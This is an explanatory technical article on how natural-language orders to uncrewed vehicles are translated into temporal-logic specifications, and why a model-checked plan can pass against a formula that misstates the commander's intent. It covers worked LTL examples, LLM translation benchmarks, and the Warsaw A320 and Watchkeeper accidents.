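# Verified mission specifications that encode the wrong intent: how to check a formula against what the commander meant

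## What model checking proves about a mission, and what it leaves open

Model checking is an automatic, exhaustive test of whether every behaviour of a modelled system satisfies a logical formula. Computer engineers first used it to find faults in circuits and programs, and robotics researchers now apply it to missions. An operator gives an uncrewed vehicle an order in ordinary language, and software turns the order into a formula. This formula is the mission's specification, which defines the behaviours the vehicle is allowed. A planner then works out a route, and a model checker either proves that the route satisfies the formula or produces a case in which the route violates it.

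A proof of this kind shows that a plan satisfies a formula, but not that the formula matches the order. If the software mistranslated the order, the model checker tests the plan against the wrong formula, and a plan that the commander would reject can pass. Engineers use the word verification for showing that a plan meets its specification, and validation for showing that the specification matches what its user needs. Model checking can verify the plan but cannot validate the formula, because nobody has written down the commander's wishes in a form that a computer could compare with it.

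### From an order to a verdict

The first step, translation, turns the text of the order and a list of atomic propositions into a formula. Atomic propositions are basic statements that the vehicle can determine to be true or false at each moment from its maps and sensors. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that must visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2. The translation is F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2, or "eventually street 5, and always not parking lot 2".

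A planner takes the formula and a map and produces a plan, a finite sequence of actions. Some planners compute the plan from the formula, so the plan satisfies it by construction. In other systems, a person or a language model writes the plan separately, and only the later check tests whether it satisfies the formula. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) describes using one specification for planners, simulators and model checkers, so one mistake in the formula can affect all of them.

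Before a model checker can check a list of waypoints, software must convert the plan into a Kripke structure, a graph of the possible states and the moves between them. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) writes this structure as K = (S, S₀, R, L), where S is the set of states, S₀ the states in which a run can begin, R the permitted moves, and L a labelling that gives the propositions true in each state. In the paper, a large language model converts the plan. It represents each fact about the world as a true-or-false variable and sets the starting values. It then writes each action as a change to those variables, with conditions under which the action may occur, and adds a counter that runs the actions in the plan's order.

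The final step checks the Kripke structure against the formula. NuSMV, the model checker that Ramani and colleagues used, can search for a run of limited length that starts in a permitted state, makes only permitted moves and breaks the formula. Such a run is a counterexample, which the operator can follow step by step to the point where the plan goes wrong. If there is none, the plan passes. Because a mission plan has a last step, a search as long as the plan will find any counterexample.

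Any error in the earlier translations carries over into the verdict. Ramani and colleagues tried the whole chain with GPT-5 on PlanBench, a set of planning problems with known answers. 6.9% of cases yielded no usable result, and in the rest, the verdicts matched the known answers 95.9% of the time. When GPT-5 judged each plan directly, without a formal model, it scored 99.6%. The formal route therefore didn't improve accuracy on this task, but it does provide an explicit model and formula that somebody can inspect. Inspection matters because some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting the plans they represented.

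Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases when translating ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. We can't infer an error rate for mission orders from one benchmark in a different formal language, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low. Still, they describe the problem that matters here, which is that a translator can produce well-formed output with the wrong meaning.

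### Traces and temporal operators

Take this order to an uncrewed vehicle:

"Search the harbour, then the airfield. Keep out of the village until the convoy has left."

Four atomic propositions are enough. The propositions h, a and v are true when the vehicle is in the harbour, at the airfield and in the village, respectively. The vehicle can be in only one place at a time, so at most one of these three is true at any step, and none is true while it is at its base. The fourth proposition, c, is true once the convoy has left and stays true from then on.

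A trace is one possible course of events, written as the set of propositions true at each step. If the vehicle starts at base, visits the harbour and then the airfield, and drives home while the convoy stays put, the trace is ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅, where ∅ marks a step at which none of the four propositions is true. One plan can produce several traces, because the vehicle does not control when the convoy leaves.

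Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about traces, and it adds a few operators to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if–then). Its original form assumes traces that never end, which suits a server better than a mission. The definitions below are for finite traces and follow *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026), with weak until added.

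| Operator | In words | Condition at a given step |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p is true now and at every later step up to the last |
| F p | eventually p | p is true now or at some later step before the trace ends |
| X p | next p | a next step exists, and p is true at it |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that one |
| p W q | p weak until q | either p U q holds, or p is true at every step to the end |

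A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at the trace's first step. For a trace of n steps numbered from 0, p U q holds at step i if q is true at some step k with i ≤ k < n and p is true at every step j with i ≤ j < k. The other operators in the table, except X, can be defined using U: F p is "true U p", G p is ¬F¬p, and p W q is (p U q) ∨ G p.

The two sides of U are easy to swap. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* defines the operator correctly in symbols but reverses the sides in its one-sentence English explanation, so a reader who relied on the English would get the rule backwards.

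Some formulas also change meaning when the trace is finite. On an endless trace, G F h requires the vehicle to return to the harbour again and again, and Menghi and colleagues use this form for patrols. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it requires only that h be true at the last step. A patrol of two places, G F h ∧ G F a, then becomes impossible, since the vehicle would have to finish in both. Formulas with the operator X can also fail at the last step. Fionda and colleagues describe a delivery robot that must charge at the step after its battery runs low, G(low → X charge). If the battery runs low at the last step, the trace violates the rule because no next step exists. Anyone who checks a mission formula therefore needs to know whether the tool assumes finite or endless traces.

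### How the wrong plan passes

The formula that the commander's order calls for is

φ* = F a ∧ (¬a U h) ∧ (¬v W c).

The first part requires the vehicle to reach the airfield. The second keeps it away from the airfield until it has reached the harbour. Because U requires its right-hand side to come true, the second part also requires the vehicle to reach the harbour, so the formula doesn't need a separate F h. The third part keeps the vehicle out of the village unless the convoy has left. It uses the weak until because the convoy might never leave during the mission, and a vehicle that stays out of the village throughout has still obeyed.

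Suppose the software generates this instead:

φ = F h ∧ F a ∧ (¬v W c).

The formula keeps the village rule and includes both places, but it omits the "then". In Menghi and colleagues' catalogue, its first two parts form the "visit" pattern, which doesn't specify the sequence of places. The commander's order required the "ordered visit" pattern.

The planner might propose the route base, airfield, harbour, base. If the convoy does not move, the trace is ∅, {a}, {h}, ∅, with steps numbered 0 to 3.

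| Part | Belongs to | Result on this trace |
|---|---|---|
| F h | φ only | True: h is true at step 2 |
| F a | φ and φ* | True: a is true at step 1 |
| ¬v W c | φ and φ* | True: v is false at every step |
| ¬a U h | φ* only | False: h first comes true at step 2, and a was already true at step 1 |

The convoy may also have left by step 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives four more traces of the same plan. The model checker has to cover all five. Changing c does not affect F h or F a, and the vehicle never enters the village. Every trace therefore satisfies φ and the plan passes, although all five would fail under φ*.

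The model checker has made no mistake, and it would have caught other faults. For example, if a plan ran from the harbour to the airfield through the village, it would return a counterexample in which the vehicle enters the village while the convoy is still there. An operator who has seen it reject that plan has good reason to trust it on the village, but may also trust it on the order of the searches, which it never tested.

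The wrong order could easily occur. A planner that works from φ can choose either sequence and will usually take the more efficient one. If the airfield is nearer the base, the vehicle goes there first.

People who write such formulas by hand make similar errors. Menghi and colleagues discuss a robot that must visit a kitchen and then an office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), "eventually the kitchen, and from then on eventually the office", but this also allows the robot to visit the office first, as long as it returns there after the kitchen. Adding ¬office U kitchen rules that out.

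### The gap in terms of sets

Fionda and colleagues write Mod(φ) for the set of all traces that satisfy φ. Let T(P) be the set of traces that a plan P can produce, and Acc the set of traces that the commander would accept. A successful model check establishes

T(P) ⊆ Mod(φ),

that is, every trace of the plan lies inside the set that the formula allows. The commander cares about something else, T(P) ⊆ Acc. The step from one to the other needs a fact about the formula, and validation is the attempt to establish it:

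Mod(φ) = Acc.

The validation gap is the difference between Mod(φ) and Acc. The formula is over-permissive if Mod(φ) contains a trace outside Acc, because it then allows behaviour that the commander would reject. It is over-restrictive if Acc contains a trace outside Mod(φ), because it then forbids behaviour that the commander would accept.

If φ* captures what the commander would accept, the generated formula φ in the example is purely over-permissive. Every trace that satisfies φ* also satisfies φ, so φ forbids nothing that it should allow. But φ also allows traces in which the vehicle reaches the airfield first. Swapping h and a turns any trace in the right order into one in the wrong order and leaves the truth of φ unchanged, so at every trace length exactly half of the traces φ allows are in the wrong order.

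Changing one letter produces the opposite error. If the village rule is written as ¬v U c, with the strong until, the formula is true only if the convoy leaves before the mission ends. The vehicle doesn't control the convoy, so for any plan the model checker can find a trace in which the convoy stays. Every plan therefore fails, even one that always avoids the village. Published patterns differ on which operator to use. Menghi and colleagues use U for "past avoidance", their pattern for staying out of a place until something has happened. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023), which presents the translator Lang2LTL, uses W and notes that the awaited event may never occur.

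A formula can both allow behavior the commander didn't intend and forbid the behavior the commander did intend. For example, exchanging the two places in F h ∧ (¬h U a) ∧ (¬v W c) produces a formula that allows only the wrong sequence.

An over-restrictive formula cannot send the vehicle outside what the commander would accept, but it can stop a sound mission, delay it or force it onto a longer route. The error often shows up before launch. In the robot trials of Lang2LTL, 12 of the 52 commands that the system translated correctly were contradictory, such as an instruction to go to a counter and never visit it, and the planner aborted each time. There is no such warning when a restriction only lengthens the route, or when a formula is over-permissive. With an over-permissive formula, the planner finds a plan, the model checker approves it, and the first sign of trouble may be the vehicle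 at the wrong place. In the example, that could mean a wasted search and a second trip. If the translator had dropped the village rule, it could mean a vehicle in the village beside the convoy.

If Mod(φ) ⊆ Acc, a plan that passes is therefore safe to accept, even if the formula is too strict. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, frame validation as checking whether every allowed behaviour matches the user's intent. One behaviour that satisfies the specification but violates the intent proves the specification invalid, but a handful of good examples cannot prove it valid, because the formula may also allow a bad trace that nobody has examined. Their framing does not cover over-restriction, which a commander with a deadline cannot ignore.

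A wrong formula does not always produce a wrong mission. A plan that goes from the base to the harbour, then to the airfield and back to base, also satisfies φ, and the commander would accept it. But the vehicle may have to replan on the way, and the new plan only has to satisfy φ. Inspecting the first plan does not check the new one, which is a reason to validate the formula as well.

If the commander could supply Acc as a second formula, a computer could check whether the specification is equivalent to it. De Giacomo and Vardi say that one formula logically implies another if every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, and software can test this in both directions. Schön and colleagues evaluate their translator this way, counting a translation as correct when it is equivalent to a reference formula in the data set. In the field there is no reference formula, because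 anyone who had one would not need the translator.

### Commander's intent

The words of an order don't fully determine what the commander would accept. Commander's intent is the purpose and desired end state of an operation, as the commander understands them. According to the Sri Lanka Navy's doctrine glossary, a statement of intent helps subordinates achieve the desired results without further orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Training material from the Marine Corps University also links intent to using judgement when there are no orders. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander’s Intent* advises officers to express it as purpose, method and end state.

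An order for a single vehicle may state the method without the purpose. Suppose the commander wants the harbour searched first because anyone who flees it will head for the airfield, where the vehicle can then find them, but the order omits this reason. If fog closes the harbour, a human subordinate who knew the purpose might go straight to the airfield and watch the road. The formula φ* forbids that, since ¬a U h keeps the vehicle away from the airfield until it has reached the harbour. Or suppose the village rule exists so that the vehicle does not draw attention to the convoy, and the convoy leaves but breaks down just beyond the last house. Then c is true and φ* allows the vehicle into the village, although the commander would want it kept out. φ* translates the order correctly, but compared with the commander's intent it is over-restrictive in the first case and over-permissive in the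 second.

The propositions also limit what model checking can prove. Schön and colleagues describe the labelling that maps each state of a vehicle to the propositions true in it, and everything else about the state is lost. The commander ordered a search of the harbour, but h records only that the vehicle is in it. A thorough search and a quick pass through the gate can produce the same trace, and no formula built from h, a, v and c can distinguish them. Someone who validates the specification has to check what the propositions stand for as well as how the formula combines them.

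### Verification and validation in engineering

The distinction between verification and validation is older than mission software and applies to any product. NASA's systems engineering guidance describes verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, down to each "shall" statement, and validation as showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment. Hurley and colleagues, who follow the IEEE's software-engineering standard, note that some fields define validation differently and that some authors doubt whether the two activities are distinct.

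Klimis (2026), in *Beyond Spec Conformance*, calls it a "validation gap" when a system is formally correct but doesn't match what people expect of it, and gives an example from payment software. One service's specification required error code 400 when a customer had too little money. A developer returned that code with a short message, and every test passed. Another team's program then failed because it relied on the structured error report that the company's style guide required. The service met its own specification but broke a requirement written in another document. A commander's unstated purpose is harder to recover because it may not be written down anywhere.

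A mission formula is both a requirement that the plan must meet and a product, the output of a translator. In a presentation to a systems engineering symposium, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) distinguish verifying and validating requirements from verifying and validating products. Verifying a requirement means checking its quality, for instance whether it is complete. Validating it means asking whether it represents what the customer needs. Verifying a product means gathering evidence that it satisfies the requirement, and validating it means trying it with representative operators in a representative setting.

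Model checking verifies the product, which here is the plan. The missing "then" is a failure to validate the requirement. A field trial of the plan might reveal it, but only after the vehicle has set off in the wrong direction. NASA's guidance is to validate early and often, while corrections are still easy. For a mission formula, that means before launch, when the correction requires adding only one clause, ¬a U h.

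## How a wrong formula comes out of translation

The faulty formula for the harbour mission lacked one clause, ¬a U h. A translator can lose a clause like that by misreading a clear order. A better translator would prevent such misreadings, but a formula can be wrong even when the translator makes no mistake with the English, because the order may have several reasonable readings, a proposition may not mean what its name suggests, or the commander may have left something unsaid.

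### Four sources of error

*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates requirements with language models small enough to run on a local machine. For the requirement "requests are not granted", the tool wrote G ¬granted, which is correct. When the researchers reworded it as "no request shall be granted", the tool wrote G ¬request, which wrongly forbids anyone to make a request, even though the English is clear. A comparable error in the harbour order would be ¬c W v, which keeps the convoy in place until the vehicle enters the village.

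Other orders have no single correct translation. "Whenever the main radio and the spare do not work, return to base" could mean that the vehicle should return when either radio fails, or only when both do. Andresel and colleagues tested a similar sentence, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually". Their tool looks up similar sentences in a store of worked examples and shows them to the model. When the store held a near copy of the sentence, translated in the "at least one fails" sense, the model produced that reading. Without the near copy, it produced the "both fail" reading. When the researchers changed the stored translation, the output changed too. Whoever fills the store may therefore decide in advance how a commander's ambiguous orders are translated, without realizing it.

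A formula can also have the right structure and the wrong propositions. In the harbour mission, c should mean that the convoy has left the village. If the software sets c from a tracker on the lead truck, c becomes true while the other trucks are still in the main street. The clause ¬v W c matches the commander's order, but the vehicle drives in among the trucks. Verbs can also become the wrong propositions. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a simulated rescue robot an action called "avoid", because the word often signals a lasting ban. If "avoid the village" becomes a proposition that is true during a detour, a single detour satisfies F avoid_village, and the vehicle can enter the village afterwards.

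Finally, a translator can't supply what the commander left out of the order. If the harbour comes first because anyone who flees it will head for the airfield, the vehicle should go on to the airfield quickly. But the order doesn't mention speed, and both {h}, {a} and the slower trace {h}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {a} satisfy ¬a U h. A logic with time limits could express a deadline, but the translator would have to guess it because the order doesn't give one.

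### Nine readings of the example order

The harbour order is "Search the harbour, then the airfield. Keep out of the village until the convoy has left." The words "then" and "until" each have three candidate translations.

| Word | Formula | Meaning | Allows | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| then | F h ∧ F a | Both places, in either order | ∅, {a}, {h}, ∅ | ∅, {h}, ∅ |
| then | F(h ∧ F a) | The airfield after the harbour, whether or not the vehicle has been there before | ∅, {a}, {h}, {a}, ∅ | ∅, {a}, {h}, ∅ |
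| then | F a ∧ (¬a U h) | The airfield, but not before the harbour | ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅ | ∅, {a}, {h}, {a}, ∅ |
| until | ¬v U c | Out of the village until the convoy leaves, and the convoy must leave | ∅, {h}, {a, c}, {v, c}, {c} | ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅ |
| until | ¬v W c | Out of the village unless the convoy has left | Both ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅ and ∅, {h}, {a, c}, {v, c}, {c} | ∅, {v}, {h}, {a}, ∅ |
| until | G ¬v | Never in the village | ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅ | ∅, {h}, {a, c}, {v, c}, {c} |

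Some of these formulas are easier to defend than others. F h ∧ F a treats "then" as "and", which people sometimes mean when dictating errands but rarely when giving orders. F(h ∧ F a) makes sense if the commander wants a fresh look at the airfield after the harbour and doesn't mind an earlier one. G ¬v suits a commander who doesn't need the vehicle in the village and expects to lift the ban in person. Under ¬v U c, every plan fails because the convoy may stay, so this reading is the hardest to defend. The formula is easy to write, though, because the operator U is called "until".

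Of the three formulas for "then", F a ∧ (¬a U h) is the strictest. It implies F(h ∧ F a), which implies F h ∧ F a. Among the formulas for "until", neither ¬v U c nor G ¬v implies the other. The weak until formula, ¬v W c, by definition allows exactly the traces that satisfy at least one of them.

Any translation of "then" can go with any translation of "until", so there are nine candidates for the whole order. Counting short traces gives an idea of how far apart they are. At each of four steps the vehicle can be in the harbour, at the airfield, in the village or elsewhere, and the convoy can leave by any of the four steps or not at all. That makes 4⁴ × 5 = 1,280 traces, if we ignore travel times. Each candidate allows the following number of them:

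| | ¬v U c | ¬v W c | G ¬v |
|---|---|---|---|
| F h ∧ F a | 340 | 390 | 250 |
| F(h ∧ F a) | 212 | 245 | 165 |
| F a ∧ (¬a U h) | 170 | 195 | 125 |

The faulty formula φ combines F h ∧ F a with ¬v W c. It is the loosest of the nine, and any plan that satisfies one of the other eight also satisfies φ. The counts measure how much freedom a formula leaves the planner, but the danger depends on which traces the planner is likely to choose.

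A single plan may not show which candidate formula the translator chose. The route from base to harbour to airfield and back to base satisfies all six candidates that do not contain ¬v U c, so a commander who approves it has not chosen among them.

### How often language models choose the wrong formula

The broadest recent test is *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* by Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026). They gave seven general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 306 sentences from Little Tricky Logic, a benchmark built around known difficulties of LTL, and 141 from textbooks. Each sentence came with a list of the propositions to use. The model checker NuSMV tested whether the output and the reference formula implied each other. Averaged over all models and prompts, 24% of the outputs were equivalent to the reference, and only about half were well-formed.

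The prompt made a large difference. In one version, the researchers presented the task as Python code and asked the model to build the formula from ready-made parts, one for each operator. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 61% to 64%. Most of the remaining errors concerned time. The models attached an operator to the wrong part of the sentence, nested operators wrongly, or wrote "always" instead of "eventually".

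The researchers ran the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, on two smaller samples. On 56 of the Little Tricky Logic sentences, with the propositions given, 46% to 54% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference, depending on the prompt. On 56 security requirements, such as rules about when a user must log in again, the range was 38% to 59%. When the model had to find the propositions in these requirements itself, and the researchers matched them to the reference by hand, the range was 40% to 47%.

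The same tests can show whether a wrong formula is over-permissive or over-restrictive, because NuSMV checked each direction of implication separately. For the Little Tricky Logic sample, with propositions given and no worked examples in the prompt, the published percentages correspond to 54 comparable formulas, 25 right and 29 wrong. Of the wrong ones, 14 were purely over-permissive, 4 were purely over-restrictive, and 11 were both. These labels follow the definitions given with the main results. The key to a summary table in the same paper swaps them, which would make 4 formulas purely over-permissive and 14 purely over-restrictive. If the main definitions are right, the model's errors were more often over-permissive, and errors of that kind give no warning before launch.

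Andresel and colleagues worked with much smaller models. Their best configuration used Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, and combined the worked examples with software that steers the model towards well-formed formulas and a parser that reports any mistakes. They tested it on 36 difficult sentences from an earlier project, nl2spec. An expert had fixed the intended formula for each sentence. After they removed worked examples that resembled the test sentences, 50% of the translations matched the expert's formula. The figure rose to 64% when they also accepted other plausible readings, so 5 of the 18 apparent errors were plausible readings that the expert hadn't chosen.

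VLTL-Bench, a benchmark by English and colleagues, separates errors in a formula's structure from errors in its propositions across three settings: a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. A translator must first find the phrases that stand for propositions (lifting), then tie each phrase to a condition in the robot's world (grounding). In the warehouse, for example, "glass for alcoholic beverage" should become wine_glass. A translator called NL2TL scored 100% in all three settings when the researchers supplied sentences with the phrases already marked. Its scores fell to 54% in search and rescue, 60% with traffic lights and 46% in the warehouse when software had to do every step.

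Grounding caused most of the drop. In search and rescue, the best of three small GPT models matched 82% of phrases to the right condition and got every phrase in a sentence right 69% of the time. In the warehouse, which has many more objects, the best results were 34% and 13%. The 46% success rate for whole translations is surprisingly high given those warehouse figures, probably because of how translations were tested. The end-to-end scores are almost identical to those from a separate experiment that tested only whether a formula accepted one good trace and rejected one bad trace. A formula can pass that test and still misclassify other traces.

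| Study | Translator | Sentences | Propositions | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danso and colleagues | Seven models, average | 447, textbook and tricky | Given | Equivalent to the reference | 24% |
| Danso and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Python prompt | Same sets | Given | Equivalent to the reference | 61–64% |
| Danso and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 tricky | Given | Equivalent to the reference | 46–54% |
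| Danso and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 on security | Found by the model, matched by hand | Equivalent to the reference | 40–47% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B with aids | 36 hard | Named in most sentences | Matches the expert's reading | 50% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B with aids | Same 36 | Named in most sentences | Any plausible reading | 64% |
| English and colleagues | NL2TL | Search and rescue | Already marked | Equivalent to the reference | 100% |
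| English and colleagues | NL2TL with GPT models | Search and rescue | Found and grounded by software | Apparently, right on two sample traces | 54% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to how often the best translators of late 2026 misread a clear order. But when an order is ambiguous or incomplete, no model can tell from the text alone which of two sensible readings the commander meant.

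### Why the published rates differ so much

The range from 24% to 100% is weak evidence about translators in general, because the studies set different tasks. The results differ partly because some tasks are harder. VLTL-Bench builds its sentences from 43 templates, which a model can learn thoroughly in training. Little Tricky Logic collects nested and conditional sentences that even experts get wrong. A real order may be harder still, since it is usually longer and its sentences depend on one another.

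The treatment of propositions matters at least as much. A translator that receives "prop_1 until prop_2" only has to work out the temporal structure. One that chooses its own propositions may pick some that the reference formula doesn't contain, and a model checker then can't compare the two formulas until somebody matches the names. The relevant score for an uncrewed vehicle includes grounding, because the vehicle acts on its own sensors and map.

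Researchers also disagree about what counts as a match. Some compare formulas character by character, and English and colleagues note that scores on older benchmarks often exceed 90% by this measure. Exact comparison is needlessly strict in one respect, since it marks (¬v U c) ∨ G ¬v as wrong when the reference is the equivalent ¬v W c. The high scores must therefore come from easier tasks. Even a test of logical equivalence can be too strict if it ignores the map. F(h ∧ F a) and F(h ∧ X F a) differ in pure logic, because only the first allows h and a to be true at the same step with no later visit to the airfield. A vehicle can't be in both places at once, so in the harbour mission the two formulas allow the same traces.

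Malformed output can shift a score as much as any of this. The summary in Danso and colleagues gives 72% as the best result of a Claude Sonnet model with the Python prompt, but the detailed results for that prompt give about 33%. In one of those runs, 269 formulas were equivalent to the reference, 145 were not, and NuSMV could not meaningfully compare another 456. The model scores 65% if we leave out the 456 and 31% if we count them as errors, and neither figure matches the 72%. A parser would catch many of the 456 before a mission, so the 65% better reflects the formulas that would reach an operator.

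### What a reference formula can't measure

Benchmark accuracy measures how often a translation φ matches the reference formula φ_ref, meaning Mod(φ) = Mod(φ_ref). A commander needs Mod(φ) = Acc. The first equation implies the second only if the reference allows exactly what the commander would accept, and the people who write benchmark formulas can't check that because they have no commander to ask.

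The expected answers in translation benchmarks can be surprising. One requirement in the tests of Andresel and colleagues is "The system shall eventually reach a safe state". The expected answer was G F safe, which on an endless trace requires the system to be safe again and again. The model answered F safe, meaning safe at least once, and the benchmark marked it wrong. Many people would prefer the model's answer. Another sentence, from the nl2spec set, is so garbled that the researchers couldn't work out its meaning even with the reference formula. A translator that produced that formula would have done so by luck or by having seen it before.

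Familiarity with the habits of the expert who wrote the reference formulas also raises the score. When Andresel and colleagues left in the worked examples that resembled the test sentences, agreement with the expert rose from 50% to 75%. Part of that gain is real skill with common sentence patterns, but part comes from learning which reading this expert prefers, and a commander may prefer a different one. The researchers say that semantic correctness can't be fully evaluated because there is no authoritative answer to compare with.

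Benchmarks also leave out some errors by design. If the researchers supply the propositions, the test can't reveal a bad one. VLTL-Bench does test grounding, but it checks only that the translator chose the right name from a list, not whether the signal behind the name is true when it should be. No reference formula contains a purpose that the commander left unsaid. A translator with a perfect score could still produce a formula that sends the vehicle into the village on the basis of one tracker.

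### The Warsaw landing of 1993

A badly chosen proposition contributed to an accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway. A pilot and a passenger died. The fullest account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

The aircraft had three means of slowing down after landing: spoilers on the wings, reverse thrust from the engines, and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reverse thrust are dangerous in flight, so the software locked them until the aircraft was "on ground". No sensor can detect that directly, and the designers defined it through the landing gear. Let s_L and s_R mean that weight is compressing the left and right shock absorbers, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each. Let w_L and w_R mean that the left and right wheels are turning faster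 than 72 knots. The conditions were then

spoilers: (s_L ∧ s_R) ∨ (w_L ∧ w_R)

reverse thrust: s_L ∧ s_R.

Air traffic control had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed, and tilted the aircraft to the right against an expected crosswind. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, neither condition held, so the spoilers and reverse thrust stayed locked. The pilot flying tried the wheel brakes after the first contact, but they took effect only about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it.

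The software did what its conditions required, so a model checker comparing it with the rule "no spoilers or reverse thrust unless on ground" would have found no error. The error was in the definition of "on ground". Spoilers reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, but under that definition the software kept them locked in this landing until the wings had already lost enough lift for the shock absorbers to compress. The pilots could not override the lock.

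The commission named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, so the definition alone isn't to blame. The crew continued the landing with a tailwind well above the permitted limit, too much speed and a late touchdown, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The commission put the design of the braking systems second, as a limit on what the crew could do. The aircraft used 755 metres of runway between the two touchdowns, and the commission estimated that it needed about 310 metres more than it had. This suggests that the delay mattered, but it doesn't prove that earlier spoilers would have prevented the accident. The commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override.

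The Warsaw conditions were too restrictive because they prevented braking that any pilot would have wanted. Such an error can kill people when it blocks a safety measure.

The opposite error destroyed a British Army drone. FlightGlobal reported that a Watchkeeper uncrewed aircraft was approaching West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014 when its software registered a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. The nose pitched down and the aircraft crashed. Investigators found that the computer had functioned "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, agreed, but preferred to call its logic "not fit for purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. A second Watchkeeper crashed in November 2015. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army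 spy drone crash* (2016) explains that the software inferred touchdown from altitude and acceleration. The aircraft had a nosewheel switch, but its only function was to keep the laser and radar from transmitting on the ground.

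## Automatic checks on the formula before anyone reads it

Software can find some wrong formulas without knowing what the commander wanted. No commander wants a formula that every possible mission breaks, or one that every possible mission satisfies. Tests for such faults can run as soon as the translator produces the formula.

The software first needs a few facts about the propositions. Without them, it treats h and a as unrelated letters and would accept F(h ∧ a), which requires the vehicle to be in the harbour and at the airfield at the same moment. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes the same problem with measured quantities. A checker that isn't given the fact that any speed above 100 is also above 80 can miss errors that depend on it. For the harbour mission, let D be a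 formula that states the known facts: the vehicle starts at base, it is in at most one of the three places at any step, and c stays true once it has become true.

### Satisfiability and validity

A formula φ is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. To test this, the software searches for a trace that satisfies D ∧ φ. *LTL satisfiability checking* (Rozier and Vardi, 2007) describes how to do this search with an ordinary model checker. The engineer builds a model that can produce every possible trace, then has the model checker try to prove that none of them satisfies D ∧ φ. Any counterexample it finds is a trace that satisfies D ∧ φ. If the proof succeeds, no trace can satisfy φ and D together.

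The search has to use finite traces, because missions end. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that means "at every other step" on endless traces but that no finite trace satisfies. For the harbour, it would be h ∧ G(h → (X ¬h ∧ X X h)). Each visit requires another two steps later, so the trace can never end. A checker built for endless traces would pass this formula, and every plan would then fail. Finite traces also simplify the search, because the software has to find only a finite trace, whereas the endless version requires a cycle that can repeat for ever (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *LTLf Satisfiability Checking*).

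A formula φ is valid if every trace satisfies it. A valid formula forbids nothing, so any plan would pass. The software tests for this by searching for a trace that satisfies D ∧ ¬φ. If there is none, φ is valid.

A valid formula, meaning one that is true whatever the system does, can look sensible. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise a requirement that a vehicle exceed a speed of 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and then stay above it for 20 seconds. One of them wrote a formula meaning "at some moment in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, it stays there for 20 seconds". If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in that period, as it is for a parked vehicle, the "if" part is false at that moment and the formula is true. If the speed is above 100 throughout the period, it stays there for 20 seconds from the start, so the formula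 is also true.

The same slip in the harbour order gives F(h → F a). The vehicle starts at base, so h is false at step 0 and the formula is already true. The check needs D to catch this, because without D a trace spent entirely in the harbour would violate the formula, and the software would report that the formula forbids something.

Even benchmark answers contain such faults. Saha and colleagues removed 18 sentence–formula pairs, 5.7% of the pairs in four published data sets, because the formula was incorrect, always true, always false, or had a different meaning on finite traces.

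### Conflicts with standing rules

A vehicle may also have rules that apply on every mission, such as never entering certain areas. Call these rules R. An order conflicts with them if no trace satisfies D ∧ φ ∧ R, even though φ and R are each satisfiable. For example, a rule that bans the vehicle from airfields, G ¬a, conflicts with every reading of the harbour order. The software can also return an unsatisfiable core, a smaller set of clauses that contradict each other. Here the core is F a and G ¬a, so the operator can see that the conflict doesn't involve the village.

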